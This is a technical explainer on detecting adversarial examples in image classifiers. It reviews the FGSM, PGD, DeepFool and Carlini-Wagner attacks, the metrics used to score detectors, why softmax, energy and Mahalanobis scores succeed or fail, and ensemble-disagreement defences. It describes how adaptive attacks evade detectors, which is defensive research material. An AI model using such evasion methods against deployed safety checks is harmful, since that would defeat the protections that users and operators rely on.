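# Detecting adversarial examples through disagreement between models

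## What does it mean to detect an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, while the right answer stays the same. The standard case is a photograph of an animal with a faint pattern of noise added. A person still sees the same animal, but an image classifier (a model that picks one label from a fixed list) names a different one. Detecting adversarial examples means spotting such inputs at test time, when they reach the model, and declining to act on its answer. Most of the research concerns images, but *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) also lists attacks on speech recognition, text, object detection and medical imaging.

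### The perturbation and its budget

Let x be a clean image, y its true label, and f the base model, which is the deployed classifier whose answers someone wants to check. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ y and the distance between x′ and x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Aldahdooh and colleagues instead require f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the prediction has to change whether or not it was originally correct. If the base model classifies x correctly, an attack that meets the first definition also meets the second. Only these correctly classified images matter here, because the model gets the others wrong without an attack.

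A norm measures the distance by turning changes to many pixels into one number. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, give the common choices. L0 counts the pixels that changed, L2 is straight-line distance, and L∞ (the max norm) is the largest change to any single pixel value. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by at most eight steps. Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable. For example, each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74.

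The budget ε also lets researchers assume that altered images keep their true labels without checking each one by hand. They choose ε small enough that the label cannot plausibly have changed, and what counts as small depends on the data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) allowed a change of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, on the grounds that each pixel is nearly always either ink or no ink and people can still read the result.

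The same paper gives a simple explanation of why such small changes have such large effects. Take a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average size m and each of the n inputs moves by ε in the direction that increases the total, the total rises by ε × m × n. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays fixed. With m = 0.1 (an invented figure), a change of 8/255 to every input value of a CIFAR-10 image moves the total by about 9.6. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

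### Three attacks that recur

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), also from Goodfellow and colleagues, changes an image by the full allowed amount in a single step, in the direction that raises the model's error fastest according to its gradient. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it caused one neural network to misclassify 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6% on the misclassified images.

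Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, stays inside the budget throughout, and usually starts from a random point near the clean image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on individual images and found that the runs ended at very similar error levels. They conjectured from this that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better, and PGD became the default test.

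The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), looks for the smallest change to an input that makes the model misclassify it. It has three versions, which measure the size of the change with the L0, L2 and L∞ norms. A setting controls how confident the model must be in the wrong answer, so the adversarial example can lie just across the boundary between two classes or deep inside the wrong one.

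FGSM and the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner are old attacks, but *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) still tests its detector on them.

### Correcting the answer or refusing it

A defender can aim to label an altered image correctly, or settle for refusing to label it. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines an error rate for each aim. A robust classifier fails on an image if it gives any point within ε of that image, including the clean image itself, a label other than the true label y. A classifier with a reject option (a selective classifier) fails if it rejects or mislabels the clean image, or if it accepts any point within ε and gives it a wrong label.

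The condition on clean images prevents a detector from succeeding by rejecting everything. Such a detector would stop every attack, but its error rate would be 100% under Tramèr's definition, which counts rejecting a clean input as a mistake. The definition also lets the system accept an altered image if it labels the image correctly. Strictly, then, the system has to avoid acting on wrong answers caused by tampering, rather than find all tampering. Tramèr proves that the gap in difficulty between rejecting adversarial examples and classifying them correctly is smaller than it seems.

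### What the attacker knows

An attacker's knowledge of the base model is separate from their knowledge of the detector, but descriptions of attacks often conflate the two. The terms white-box (the attacker has the model's weights) and black-box (the attacker sees only inputs and outputs) describe knowledge of the base model. A non-adaptive attack ignores the detector, but it can still be white-box, since an attacker can know every weight in the base model without knowing that a detector screens its inputs. An adaptive attack takes the detector into account and tries to both fool the base model and evade the detector.

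Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of this second kind of knowledge. The zero-knowledge attacker is the non-adaptive one, and the perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have the detector itself. This attacker builds a substitute and relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Carlini and Wagner treat the zero-knowledge test as a minimum that any detector should pass easily, and their adaptive attacks got past all ten detectors they examined. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without a statement of what the attacker knew. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the taxonomy from the US standards institute, also classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge, along with goals and capabilities.

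### Scoring a detector

A typical detector computes a suspicion score for each input and rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Its true-positive rate is the share of attacked inputs it rejects, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it rejects. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never lowers them, so a single pair of rates describes the detector at only one threshold.

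AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one, with a tie counting as half. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) notes the equivalent result for out-of-distribution inputs. This makes AUROC easy to work out by hand. Out of all pairs of one attacked and one clean input, it is the fraction in which the attacked input has the higher score, again counting ties as half.

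Suppose the suspicion score is one minus the model's confidence. Three clean images get confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and so suspicion scores of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.40. Attack A leaves the model fairly unsure on two of its three images. Attack B makes the model very sure of the wrong answer on two of its three. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Attacked image | Model's confidence | Suspicion | Clean images with a lower score |
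|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 of 3 |
| A2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3 of 3 |
| A3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 3 of 3 |
| B1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 of 3 |
| B2 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 of 3 |
| B3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2 of 3 |

Against attack A, the detector scores the attacked image as more suspicious than the clean one in 7 of 9 pairs, an AUROC of 0.78. Against attack B, it does so in only 2 of 9 pairs, an AUROC of 0.22, which is worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. Reversing the score raises the AUROC for attack B to 0.78 but lowers it for attack A to 0.22, so the defender would have to know in advance which attack was coming.

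FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of attacks. With only three attacked images, the detector has to catch all of them to reach 95%, so for attack A the threshold must go below 0.10. At that threshold the detector also rejects two of the three clean images, which gives an FPR95 of 67%. A threshold of 0.45 would have caught two of the three attacked images with no false alarms. FPR95 is useful because a detector with a respectable AUROC can still reject many clean images when its threshold is set to catch the last few attacks.

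Papers differ on which class they label "positive", so these figures are easy to misread. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, for instance, labels normal images positive and adversarial ones negative. Swapping the labels leaves AUROC unchanged, provided the score's direction is also reversed, but it changes FPR95. If clean images are the positive class, FPR95 is the share of attacked images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of clean ones. For attack A that is 33%, half the figure obtained from the same six scores when adversarial images are the positive class.

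### Three targets that people confuse

A warning score can be after any of three things.

- Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs do not come from the distribution that supplied the training data. A photograph of a house number, shown to a classifier that knows only animals and vehicles, has no right answer on the list.
- Misclassified inputs are ordinary inputs that the model gets wrong, such as a blurry cat that it labels a dog.
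- Tampered inputs are ones that someone has altered in order to cause an error.

These categories overlap, but they are not the same. A model may correctly classify an unfamiliar kind of image. A failed attack leaves a tampered image that the model still labels correctly, and researchers must decide whether to count it as a detection target. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often study the three problems separately, and that methods built to find misclassified inputs often fail on the other two. They propose a single score for all three. *AD²* (2026), which deals with attacks on the cameras of self-driving systems, combines two of the problems by examining whether a detector can flag attacked images as out-of-distribution anomalies. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it needs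 to be tested.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) provides the clearest illustration, because it tests one score on all three targets with the same models, fourteen publicly available CIFAR-10 classifiers. The score is the largest softmax probability, the most common confidence score. Softmax turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities that add up to one. The attack was non-adaptive PGD.

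| What the score had to separate | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers from right ones, clean images | 0.920 |
| House numbers (SVHN) from CIFAR-10 images | 0.890 |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) from CIFAR-10 images | 0.853 |
| Attacked from clean images, ε = 2/255 | 0.370 |
| Attacked from clean images, ε = 4/255 | 0.105 |
| Attacked from clean images, ε = 8/255 | 0.023 |

A team that validated this score on the first three rows would have had good reason to trust it. On attacked images it fails as it did on attack B, but far worse, because PGD makes the models very confident in the wrong class. Reversing the score would give 0.977 at 8/255 but only 0.110 on the house numbers. Failed attacks have little effect on these results, since plain PGD at 4/255 changed 98% of predictions in a related run on four of the models.

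There is also a theoretical reason not to expect one score to serve every purpose. Paplhám and colleagues show that the best possible score for OOD detection is an input's probability density under the foreign distribution divided by its density under the familiar one. This ratio depends on neither the labels nor the classifier, whereas the best possible score for finding errors is the model's expected loss on that input. Using CIFAR-10 images with about fifty human labels each, they also ranked fourteen uncertainty methods by how well they found the model's avoidable error. That ranking was barely correlated with the ranking by OOD detection (0.18 for similar foreign images and 0.04 for dissimilar ones). The ratio is even less suited to tampering, because its numerator is the density of the attacker's inputs, which an adaptive attacker chooses after studying the detector.

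### Where a detector can get its signal

The signals that take the least computation are the base model's own scores on the input, such as its confidence or its predictive entropy (how evenly it spreads its probability over the labels). *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (2026) lists predictive entropy among the established methods. Ensemble disagreement compares the answers of several models, all trained before the input arrived, and treats a split vote as suspicious. In retraining-based disagreement, the defender trains again after the input arrives, with that input included, and observes whether, or how easily, the prediction on it changes.

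## Why do confidence scores and out-of-distribution detectors miss adversarial inputs?

Post-hoc detectors work from the base model's own computations, so a defender can attach one to a finished classifier without retraining. Three typical scores are the largest softmax probability, the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance. Each assumes something about how a classifier responds to abnormal inputs, and these assumptions come mostly from work on out-of-distribution images, which nobody has optimized to fool the classifier.

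### What the three scores assume

An image classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest. Write z_k for the logit of class k. The largest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline detector in 2016, is

max_k exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The detector rejects an input when this number is low. The assumption is that an abnormal input leaves the classifier undecided between classes.

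Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the score ignores how large the logits are overall. The energy score keeps that information:

E(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

The temperature T is a constant, here set to 1. When one logit is far above the others, the energy is close to minus that logit. Large logits make the energy strongly negative, and the detector rejects an input when its energy is too high. The score is based on the assumption that an abnormal input gives the classifier little evidence for any class.

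The Mahalanobis distance looks further inside the network, at the features, which are the internal values from which the network computes its logits. Let f(x) be the list of features for input x, μ_k the average of that list over the training images of class k, and C the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The distance to the nearest class is

D(x) = min_k (f(x) − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_k)

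With a single feature, this distance is the squared number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest class average. The assumption is that an abnormal input lands far from every class. The original detector, from 2018, combines these distances from several layers of the network. According to *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020), a logistic regression sets the weight of each layer, and fitting it requires examples of both normal and abnormal inputs.

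### How an attack can raise confidence

Suppose a classifier can label images only as cat, dog or horse. The table gives invented logits for a clean photograph of a cat, an out-of-distribution image, and three adversarial versions of the cat photograph.

| Input | Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Prediction | Largest softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 4, 2, 1 | cat | 0.844 | −4.17 |
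| Foreign image | 1, 0.5, 0.2 | cat | 0.486 | −1.72 |
| Attacked cat, just past the boundary | 3, 3.2, 1 | dog | 0.518 | −3.86 |
| Attacked cat, top two logits swapped | 2, 4, 1 | dog | 0.844 | −4.17 |
| Attacked cat, deep in the wrong class | 2, 8, 1 | dog | 0.997 | −8.00 |

The foreign image fits the detectors' assumptions. Its logits are small and close together, so its confidence is low and its energy is high. The attacked cat image just past the decision boundary also has low confidence, so a softmax detector has a fair chance of flagging it.

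Swapping the clean photograph's top two logits leaves both scores unchanged, because neither formula depends on which class a logit belongs to. The same is true of predictive entropy and any other score that doesn't change when the class names are shuffled. No threshold on such a score can separate the clean photograph from the adversarial image with the swapped logits, even though the classifier labels only the clean one correctly.

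In the last row, the attacked image looks safer than the clean one on both scores. PGD tends to produce images like this because it maximizes the model's error, usually measured as minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. That error is 0.17 for the clean cat image, 0.86 just past the boundary and 6.00 in the last row. Crossing the boundary is enough to fool the classifier, but PGD keeps raising the error with whatever budget remains.

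A large error doesn't require high confidence, since dog and horse could each get a probability of about 0.5. In practice, though, one wrong class often gets nearly all the probability, and the AUROC then falls below 0.5, as it did for softmax in the tests by Kalita and Singh.

Energy scores can be even worse than softmax confidence at detecting adversarial inputs. Softmax confidence cannot exceed 1, so an attacked image at 0.999 scores only slightly higher than a clean one at 0.99. Energy keeps falling as the wrong logit grows, and detectors treat low energy as a sign of a normal input, so the attacked image can look much more normal than the clean one.

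### Sixteen detectors against four attacks

In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested how widespread this problem is. They added adversarial examples to OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that covered natural shifts but not attacks, and evaluated sixteen of its post-hoc detectors. Their overview of the papers that introduced these detectors lists adversarial examples among the test data for only one, the Mahalanobis detector.

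The base model was ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Two larger networks, ResNet-50 and Swin-T, were the base models for the full 1,000-class ImageNet. The published AUROCs for the 200-class subset and for Swin-T are identical, probably because of a copying error, so the figures below leave both out.

All four attacks were non-adaptive, with full access to the base model:

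- PGD and FGSM had a budget of 8/255 on the CIFAR sets and 4/255 on ImageNet.
- DeepFool looks for the smallest change that carries an image across a class boundary.
- Masked PGD changes one square patch without any limit, so the alteration is visible.

The AUROCs compare attacked test images with clean ones, though the paper implies this rather than stating it. These are the results for five of the detectors on ImageNet with ResNet-50:

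| Detector | PGD | Masked PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.041 | 0.222 | 0.705 | 0.608 |
| Energy | 0.001 | 0.106 | 0.744 | 0.638 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.557 | 0.484 | 0.684 | 0.581 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.9995 | 0.900 | 0.529 | 0.492 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.952 | 0.510 | 0.733 | 0.651 |

Against PGD, nine of the sixteen detectors had an AUROC below 0.01. Against FGSM, the same nine scored between 0.597 and 0.744, with eight at 0.66 or higher. Both attacks targeted the same network with the same budget. Failed attacks explain little of the gap, since FGSM fooled the network 93% of the time and PGD nearly always.

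The cat example suggests a reason, although Lorenz and colleagues did not test it. FGSM takes a single step, which often changes the prediction without giving the new one high confidence. DeepFool moves an image toward the nearest decision boundary and stops soon after crossing it. Both should leave many images with lower confidence than a typical clean photograph, so a confidence score can detect some of them. PGD continues past the boundary to where the network is most confident.

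Reversing the score doesn't work here either, because the reversed energy score would get 0.999 against PGD but only 0.256 against FGSM. Rejecting both unusually high and unusually low energies would avoid that problem, but it would still miss the attacked cat image with the swapped logits. An attacker can also aim for the normal range, for example by using the confidence setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

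The failure was milder on smaller images. Softmax scored 0.436 against PGD on CIFAR-10 and 0.270 on CIFAR-100. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that detectors tend to do well on either natural shifts or attacks, but rarely on both. They recommended that OOD detection papers include at least one strong non-adaptive attack and not rely on FGSM, because a single step is too weak a test.

### What feature distances catch

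The Mahalanobis rows in that table are counter-evidence. On ImageNet, the plain Mahalanobis distance separated PGD images from clean ones almost perfectly, and it also did well on masked PGD. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it scored 0.845 and 0.842 against PGD, far above softmax. The relative version, which subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole, scored 0.827 and 0.771.

A distance and a confidence score can give opposite results for the same image. Suppose a network has a single feature, where cats average 0, dogs average 4 and each class has a standard deviation of 1, and the dog logit rises steadily with that feature. (These numbers are again invented.) An attack that moves a cat image to 10 makes the network extremely confident that the image is a dog, even though it lies six standard deviations from the average dog. Its softmax and energy scores look very safe, but its squared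 distance of 36 exposes the attack. An attack that stops at 2.2, just past the midpoint, leaves the image 1.8 standard deviations from the average dog. About 7% of genuine dogs are at least that far out, so the distance would hardly look suspicious.

The measured results are consistent with this explanation. On ImageNet, the plain Mahalanobis distance was close to chance against FGSM (0.529) and DeepFool (0.492), the two attacks that the energy score detected best. Lorenz and colleagues credit both Mahalanobis detectors with partial success against FGSM as well as PGD, which is generous. The relative version scored 0.733 against FGSM, slightly below the energy score's 0.744.

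Other feature distances did less well. The distance to the nearest training images scored 0.557 against PGD on ImageNet, only a little better than chance, and 0.692 on CIFAR-10. Post-hoc detectors can still catch some adversarial examples, since the Mahalanobis distance catches PGD. But PGD is the default test in this field, so a paper that reported only PGD results could make the Mahalanobis distance look like a solution. The attackers in these tests also knew nothing about the detector, so they had no reason to keep the features near a class average.

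### A combined score in 2026

One response is to combine several signals, in the hope that an attack which hides from one will show up in another. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, tested this idea against fifteen existing post-hoc detectors. Their detector computes three numbers for each image:

- the energy, after subtracting from each logit its average on clean images;
- the fragility of the prediction, which compares the lead of the top logit over the next four with how quickly that lead changes when the features change;
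- the amount by which the predicted probabilities shift when the image is mirrored or slightly cropped.

The detector puts the three numbers on a common scale by subtracting each number's mean on clean images and dividing by its standard deviation. It then takes a weighted average, in which the weight of number j is proportional to exp(r_j / 0.6). Here r_j is the amount by which number j exceeds a threshold set on clean images, or zero if it is below the threshold.

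Suppose an image has a standardized energy of −1, which looks very safe, a fragility of 2.5 and a shift of 1, and only the fragility exceeds its threshold, by 1.2. The weights are then about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, and the final score is 1.97. A plain average would give 0.83, because the low energy would offset much of the high fragility. On attacked images, the unequal weighting gave a mean AUROC of 0.658, against 0.619 for equal weights. On natural foreign images, equal weights did slightly better (0.829 against 0.827).

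Gursoy and Mansard used a broader protocol than Lorenz and colleagues. They tested four ImageNet networks: ResNet-50, RegNet, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. They ran ten attacks on each, including FGSM, PGD, masked PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack (a standard set of attacks). Attacks with an L∞ budget could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. Every attack targeted only the classifier, not the detector. They calibrated the detector on at most 5,000 clean images, with no attacked or out-of-distribution images. The AUROCs measure how well it separates attacked images from clean ImageNet test images.

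TriScore had the highest mean AUROC on all four networks, from 0.621 on ResNet-50 to 0.720 on RegNet, but the margins were small. The best of the fifteen baselines reached 0.604 on ResNet-50 and 0.711 on RegNet, and on Swin-T the lead was less than half a percentage point. TriScore's lead over GEN, the strongest baseline on Swin-T, was probably not due to chance, since resampling the test images gave a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.82 points.

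Even TriScore, the winner, would be hard to use, because it had to reject between 71% and 89% of clean images to catch 95% of attacked ones. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, it caught between 6% and 13% of attacked ones, while flagging images at random would catch 5%. Gursoy and Mansard rightly claim robustness only against non-adaptive attacks. When they let the attacker target TriScore as well as the classifier, 86% to 99% of images fooled the classifier and passed the detector at the same 5% threshold.

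A detector's performance on natural out-of-distribution images did not reliably predict its performance on attacked ones. CADRef, a feature-based detector, had the highest mean AUROC on the natural images, at 0.871, but scored about 28 points lower on attacked ones. Seven baselines beat TriScore on the natural images. The comparison did not include the Mahalanobis distance, the detector with the best earlier record against PGD.

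### Why the two comparisons disagree about PGD

Both studies tested softmax and energy scores on ResNet-50 with ImageNet images and limited PGD and FGSM perturbations to 4/255. Their AUROCs nearly match for two of the four attacks they share but differ widely for the other two.

| Attack | Softmax, Lorenz and colleagues | Softmax, Gursoy and Mansard | Energy, Lorenz and colleagues | Energy, Gursoy and Mansard |
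|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.705 | 0.709 | 0.744 | 0.735 |
| DeepFool | 0.608 | 0.610 | 0.638 | 0.610 |
| PGD | 0.041 | 0.574 | 0.001 | 0.494 |
| Masked PGD | 0.222 | 0.572 | 0.106 | 0.526 |

Gursoy and Mansard do not discuss the discrepancy. The two attacks with conflicting results take many small steps, and their effect depends on the number and size of those steps, so a difference in settings is the most likely cause. The network is a less likely cause, since it classified about 76% of clean images correctly in both studies.

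Other results also suggest that "PGD at a given budget" describes an attack too loosely. In a separate test of TriScore on Swin-T, Gursoy and Mansard ran their own version of PGD, again at 4/255 and aimed only at the classifier, and 16% of the images were both misclassified and accepted. PGD rarely fails to fool this network, so the detector must have caught most of the adversarial images, yet its AUROC against PGD on Swin-T was only 0.629 in the main comparison. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, softmax scored 0.436 in the study by Lorenz and colleagues and 0.023 in the one by Kalita and Singh, who used different networks.

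Confidence scores therefore do worse than chance against some versions of PGD but not others. In both comparisons, though, neither softmax nor energy reached an AUROC of 0.75 against any of the four attacks on ResNet-50.

### Whether an attacked image is out of distribution at all

Chen and colleagues argued in 2020 that an OOD detector that accepts an adversarial image may be doing its job. They consider changes that preserve an image's meaning. By their definition, the changed image keeps both its label and its status as in-distribution or out-of-distribution. For example, if a classifier trained on cats mislabels a cat photograph with faint noise added, the detector is still right to accept the photograph as in-distribution.

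Chen and colleagues tested nine detectors on PGD images made against CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers with a perturbation budget of 1/255. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of clean images. The softmax detector flagged 10.75% of the attacked images on CIFAR-10 and 0.06% on CIFAR-100, while the Mahalanobis detector flagged 7.13% and 4.29%. No detector flagged more than 12.95% on either dataset, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that attacked images are closer to normal images than to out-of-distribution ones.

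That experiment only weakly supports the definition. Bad detectors would also produce low flagging rates, whether or not the images were in-distribution, and 1/255 is an eighth of the budget that Lorenz and colleagues used on the same datasets. Their near-perfect Mahalanobis result on ImageNet also shows that PGD images can differ from clean ones in ways a simple statistic can detect. An attacked image of a cat is in-distribution in the sense that it depicts the same kind of thing as the training data, but not in the sense of its pixels, because a camera would almost never produce that exact pattern.

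Lorenz and colleagues tried to combine the two senses. They kept the definition from Chen and colleagues but added the condition that the attack must also change the classifier's attention map, a heatmap of the regions that contributed most to its prediction. This condition is a doubtful basis for a detector, because in their own measurements DeepFool left the heatmaps of many images almost unchanged.

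Under this definition, a robust OOD detector should accept some adversarial inputs. Chen and colleagues count it as an error when a detector rejects a normal image because of a small perturbation. In their example, an attacker alters a stop sign so that the detector rejects it and the car never acts on it. A detector that is robust in their sense has to accept the altered sign. It should also accept the sign if the attacker has altered it to fool the classifier instead, and the car then depends on the classifier to read it correctly.

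### Attacks that start from a foreign input

An attacker can also start with an out-of-distribution (OOD) image and perturb it until the OOD detector accepts it as normal. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a mailbox that passes the detector. The classifier then has to choose one of its known labels and calls the mailbox a stop sign. This is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, because none of the classifier's labels was correct for the mailbox even before the perturbation. The attacker's main target is also the detector, whose output has to change, rather than the classifier.

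OOD detectors are very vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations. Chen and colleagues perturbed normal images to look foreign and foreign images to look normal, each by at most 1/255, and measured how well detectors could still tell the two groups apart. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the softmax detector's AUROC, averaged over six foreign datasets, fell from 0.916 to 0.103, and the Mahalanobis detector's fell from 0.885 to 0.325. The best standard method, which was trained on a large collection of outside images, fell from 0.986 to 0.343. Because both groups were perturbed, these figures do not isolate the effect of perturbing the foreign images.

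ALOE defends against these attacks by changing how the base model is trained. For each normal training image, it searches within the budget for the perturbation that most increases the model's error, and trains the model to give the right label anyway. For each outside image, it searches for the perturbation that makes the model's probabilities least even, and trains the model to spread them equally over all classes. Combined with ODIN, an adjusted softmax score, ALOE raised the AUROC under attack from 0.343 to 0.927 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.200 to 0.666 on CIFAR-100.

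ALOE did not similarly improve detection of ordinary adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 8.85% of the PGD images aimed at the classifier, fewer than the 10.75% that plain softmax flagged on a normally trained model.

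## Do separately trained models disagree on adversarial examples?

Every score in those comparisons came from the base model alone, which is the model the attacker optimizes against. Ensemble disagreement also uses other models. A defender trains several networks on the same data but varies the random seed (which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images), the architecture, or both. The networks mostly give the same answers on ordinary images because they all learned from the same labels, but nothing in training makes them agree on other images.

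An attacker can use one network's gradient to alter a cat photograph until it crosses that network's boundary between cat and dog. Other networks may have different boundaries and still classify the photograph as a cat, and this disagreement reveals the attack. The method works only if the networks agree on clean inputs and the attack doesn't transfer from one to the others.

### Two ways to measure a split

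The simplest measure is the vote-disagreement rate, the share of models that don't give the most common answer. With M models, it is

1 − (votes for the most common label) / M

This measure ignores how sure each model is. Mutual information takes the probabilities into account. Let p_i be the list of class probabilities from model i, let p̄ be the average of these lists over all M models, and let H be entropy, H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k. Then

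mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_i H(p_i)

The first term is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual models. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between the models. It is zero only when all the models give identical probabilities.

Suppose five models classify photographs as cat, dog or horse. A model that is sure gives its chosen class 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each. A model that is unsure gives cat 0.50, dog 0.40 and horse 0.10. (The numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural.)

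| Input | Answers | Vote disagreement | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 5 cat, all sure | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Blurred cat | 5 cat, all unsure | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Attack that fools one model | 4 cat, 1 dog, all sure | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Attack that fools three models | 2 cat, 2 dog, 1 horse, all sure | 0.6 | 1.07 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
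| Attack that fools all five | 5 dog, all sure | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0 |

When the attack fools one model, the average probability of cat is (4 × 0.90 + 0.05) / 5 = 0.73. The averages for dog and horse are 0.22 and 0.05. The entropy of the averaged prediction is 0.71, and subtracting 0.39 leaves 0.32.

The blurred cat has high entropy but no mutual information, because all five models make the same uncertain prediction. The attack that fools all five models gets the same scores as the clean photograph, so neither measure can detect it.

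### Which measure does better depends on the attack

In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) compared these quantities on attacked images. They trained ensembles of ten networks and attacked a single network with FGSM and PGD at 8/255. They kept only the images that this network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, and measured how well each quantity separated the attacked images from the originals.

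The entropy of the averaged prediction detected FGSM examples better than mutual information and related measures of disagreement between models, but those measures did best against PGD. The attacked network's own entropy did worse than chance against PGD, because PGD had raised that network's confidence.

The table suggests an explanation that Schweighofer and colleagues did not test. FGSM images may resemble the blurred cat, for which the models make uncertain predictions that only entropy detects. PGD images are closer to the attack that fools one model, because the other networks don't fully share the attacked network's confident mistake.

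Results on natural out-of-distribution images were again a poor guide to results on adversarial examples. Schweighofer and colleagues tested sixteen pairings of familiar and unfamiliar image sets, and a measure of disagreement between models performed best in only one. They do not claim robustness, because their attacks were not designed to fool the other nine networks.

### Training for disagreement

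Ordinary training leaves the differences between models to chance. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, made those differences part of the training objective. They trained five networks together to minimize

(average error on clean images) + λ × (average agreement on noisy copies)

The constant λ sets the weight of the second term. The agreement between two networks is the sum, over all classes, of the product of their probabilities for each class. In the invented example, two networks that both give cat a high probability have an agreement of 0.815. If one gives cat a high probability and the other gives dog a high probability, their agreement is 0.0925.

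The noise is random and slight, so a noisy cat is still plainly a cat, and the second term penalizes networks even for agreeing on the right answer. Bagnall and colleagues accept this because it makes the networks' boundaries more varied while the first term keeps them accurate on clean images. (Later methods push models apart on the test inputs themselves rather than on noise.)

At test time, each network ranks the classes, with 0 for the most likely, 1 for the next, and so on. The detector adds up the five ranks for each class and uses the lowest total as the disagreement score. It rejects an image if the score is above 2 on MNIST or above 5 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 threshold is lenient. If two networks choose cat, two choose dog and one chooses horse, and the other three all rank cat second, cat has the lowest total, 3, and the detector accepts the image.

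The next table shows the share of images that the detector rejected. In the four rows marked "on the ensemble", the attacker had the weights of all five networks. It tried to fool them together but ignored the disagreement score. The basic iterative attack applies FGSM repeatedly and is similar to PGD. In the last row, the attacker did not know about the defence.

| Input | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
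| Clean | 0.9% | 4.6% |
| Random noise | 30.4% | 39.2% |
| FGSM on the ensemble | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Basic iterative on the ensemble | 99.7% | 48.8% |
| DeepFool on the ensemble | 45.0% | 42.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner on the ensemble | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner, unaware of the ensemble | 3.4% | 6.4% |

The attacker who knew least was the hardest to detect. On MNIST, this attacker's adversarial images mostly failed to transfer, and the ensemble still classified 81.6% of them correctly. The networks usually agreed on the right answer, so there was little disagreement to detect.

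On CIFAR-10, however, the attack cut accuracy from 81.6% on clean images to 48.4%, and the detector rejected only 6.4% of the attacked images, barely above its false-alarm rate. Half of the images it accepted were misclassified. The attack didn't need a large distortion. Its average L2 change was 1.3, less than the 1.74 produced by moving every value by 8/255. A stronger setting of the same attack cut accuracy to 9.6%, and the detector rejected 7.0% of the images. The average distortion at that setting was 3.3, which Bagnall and colleagues considered very high.

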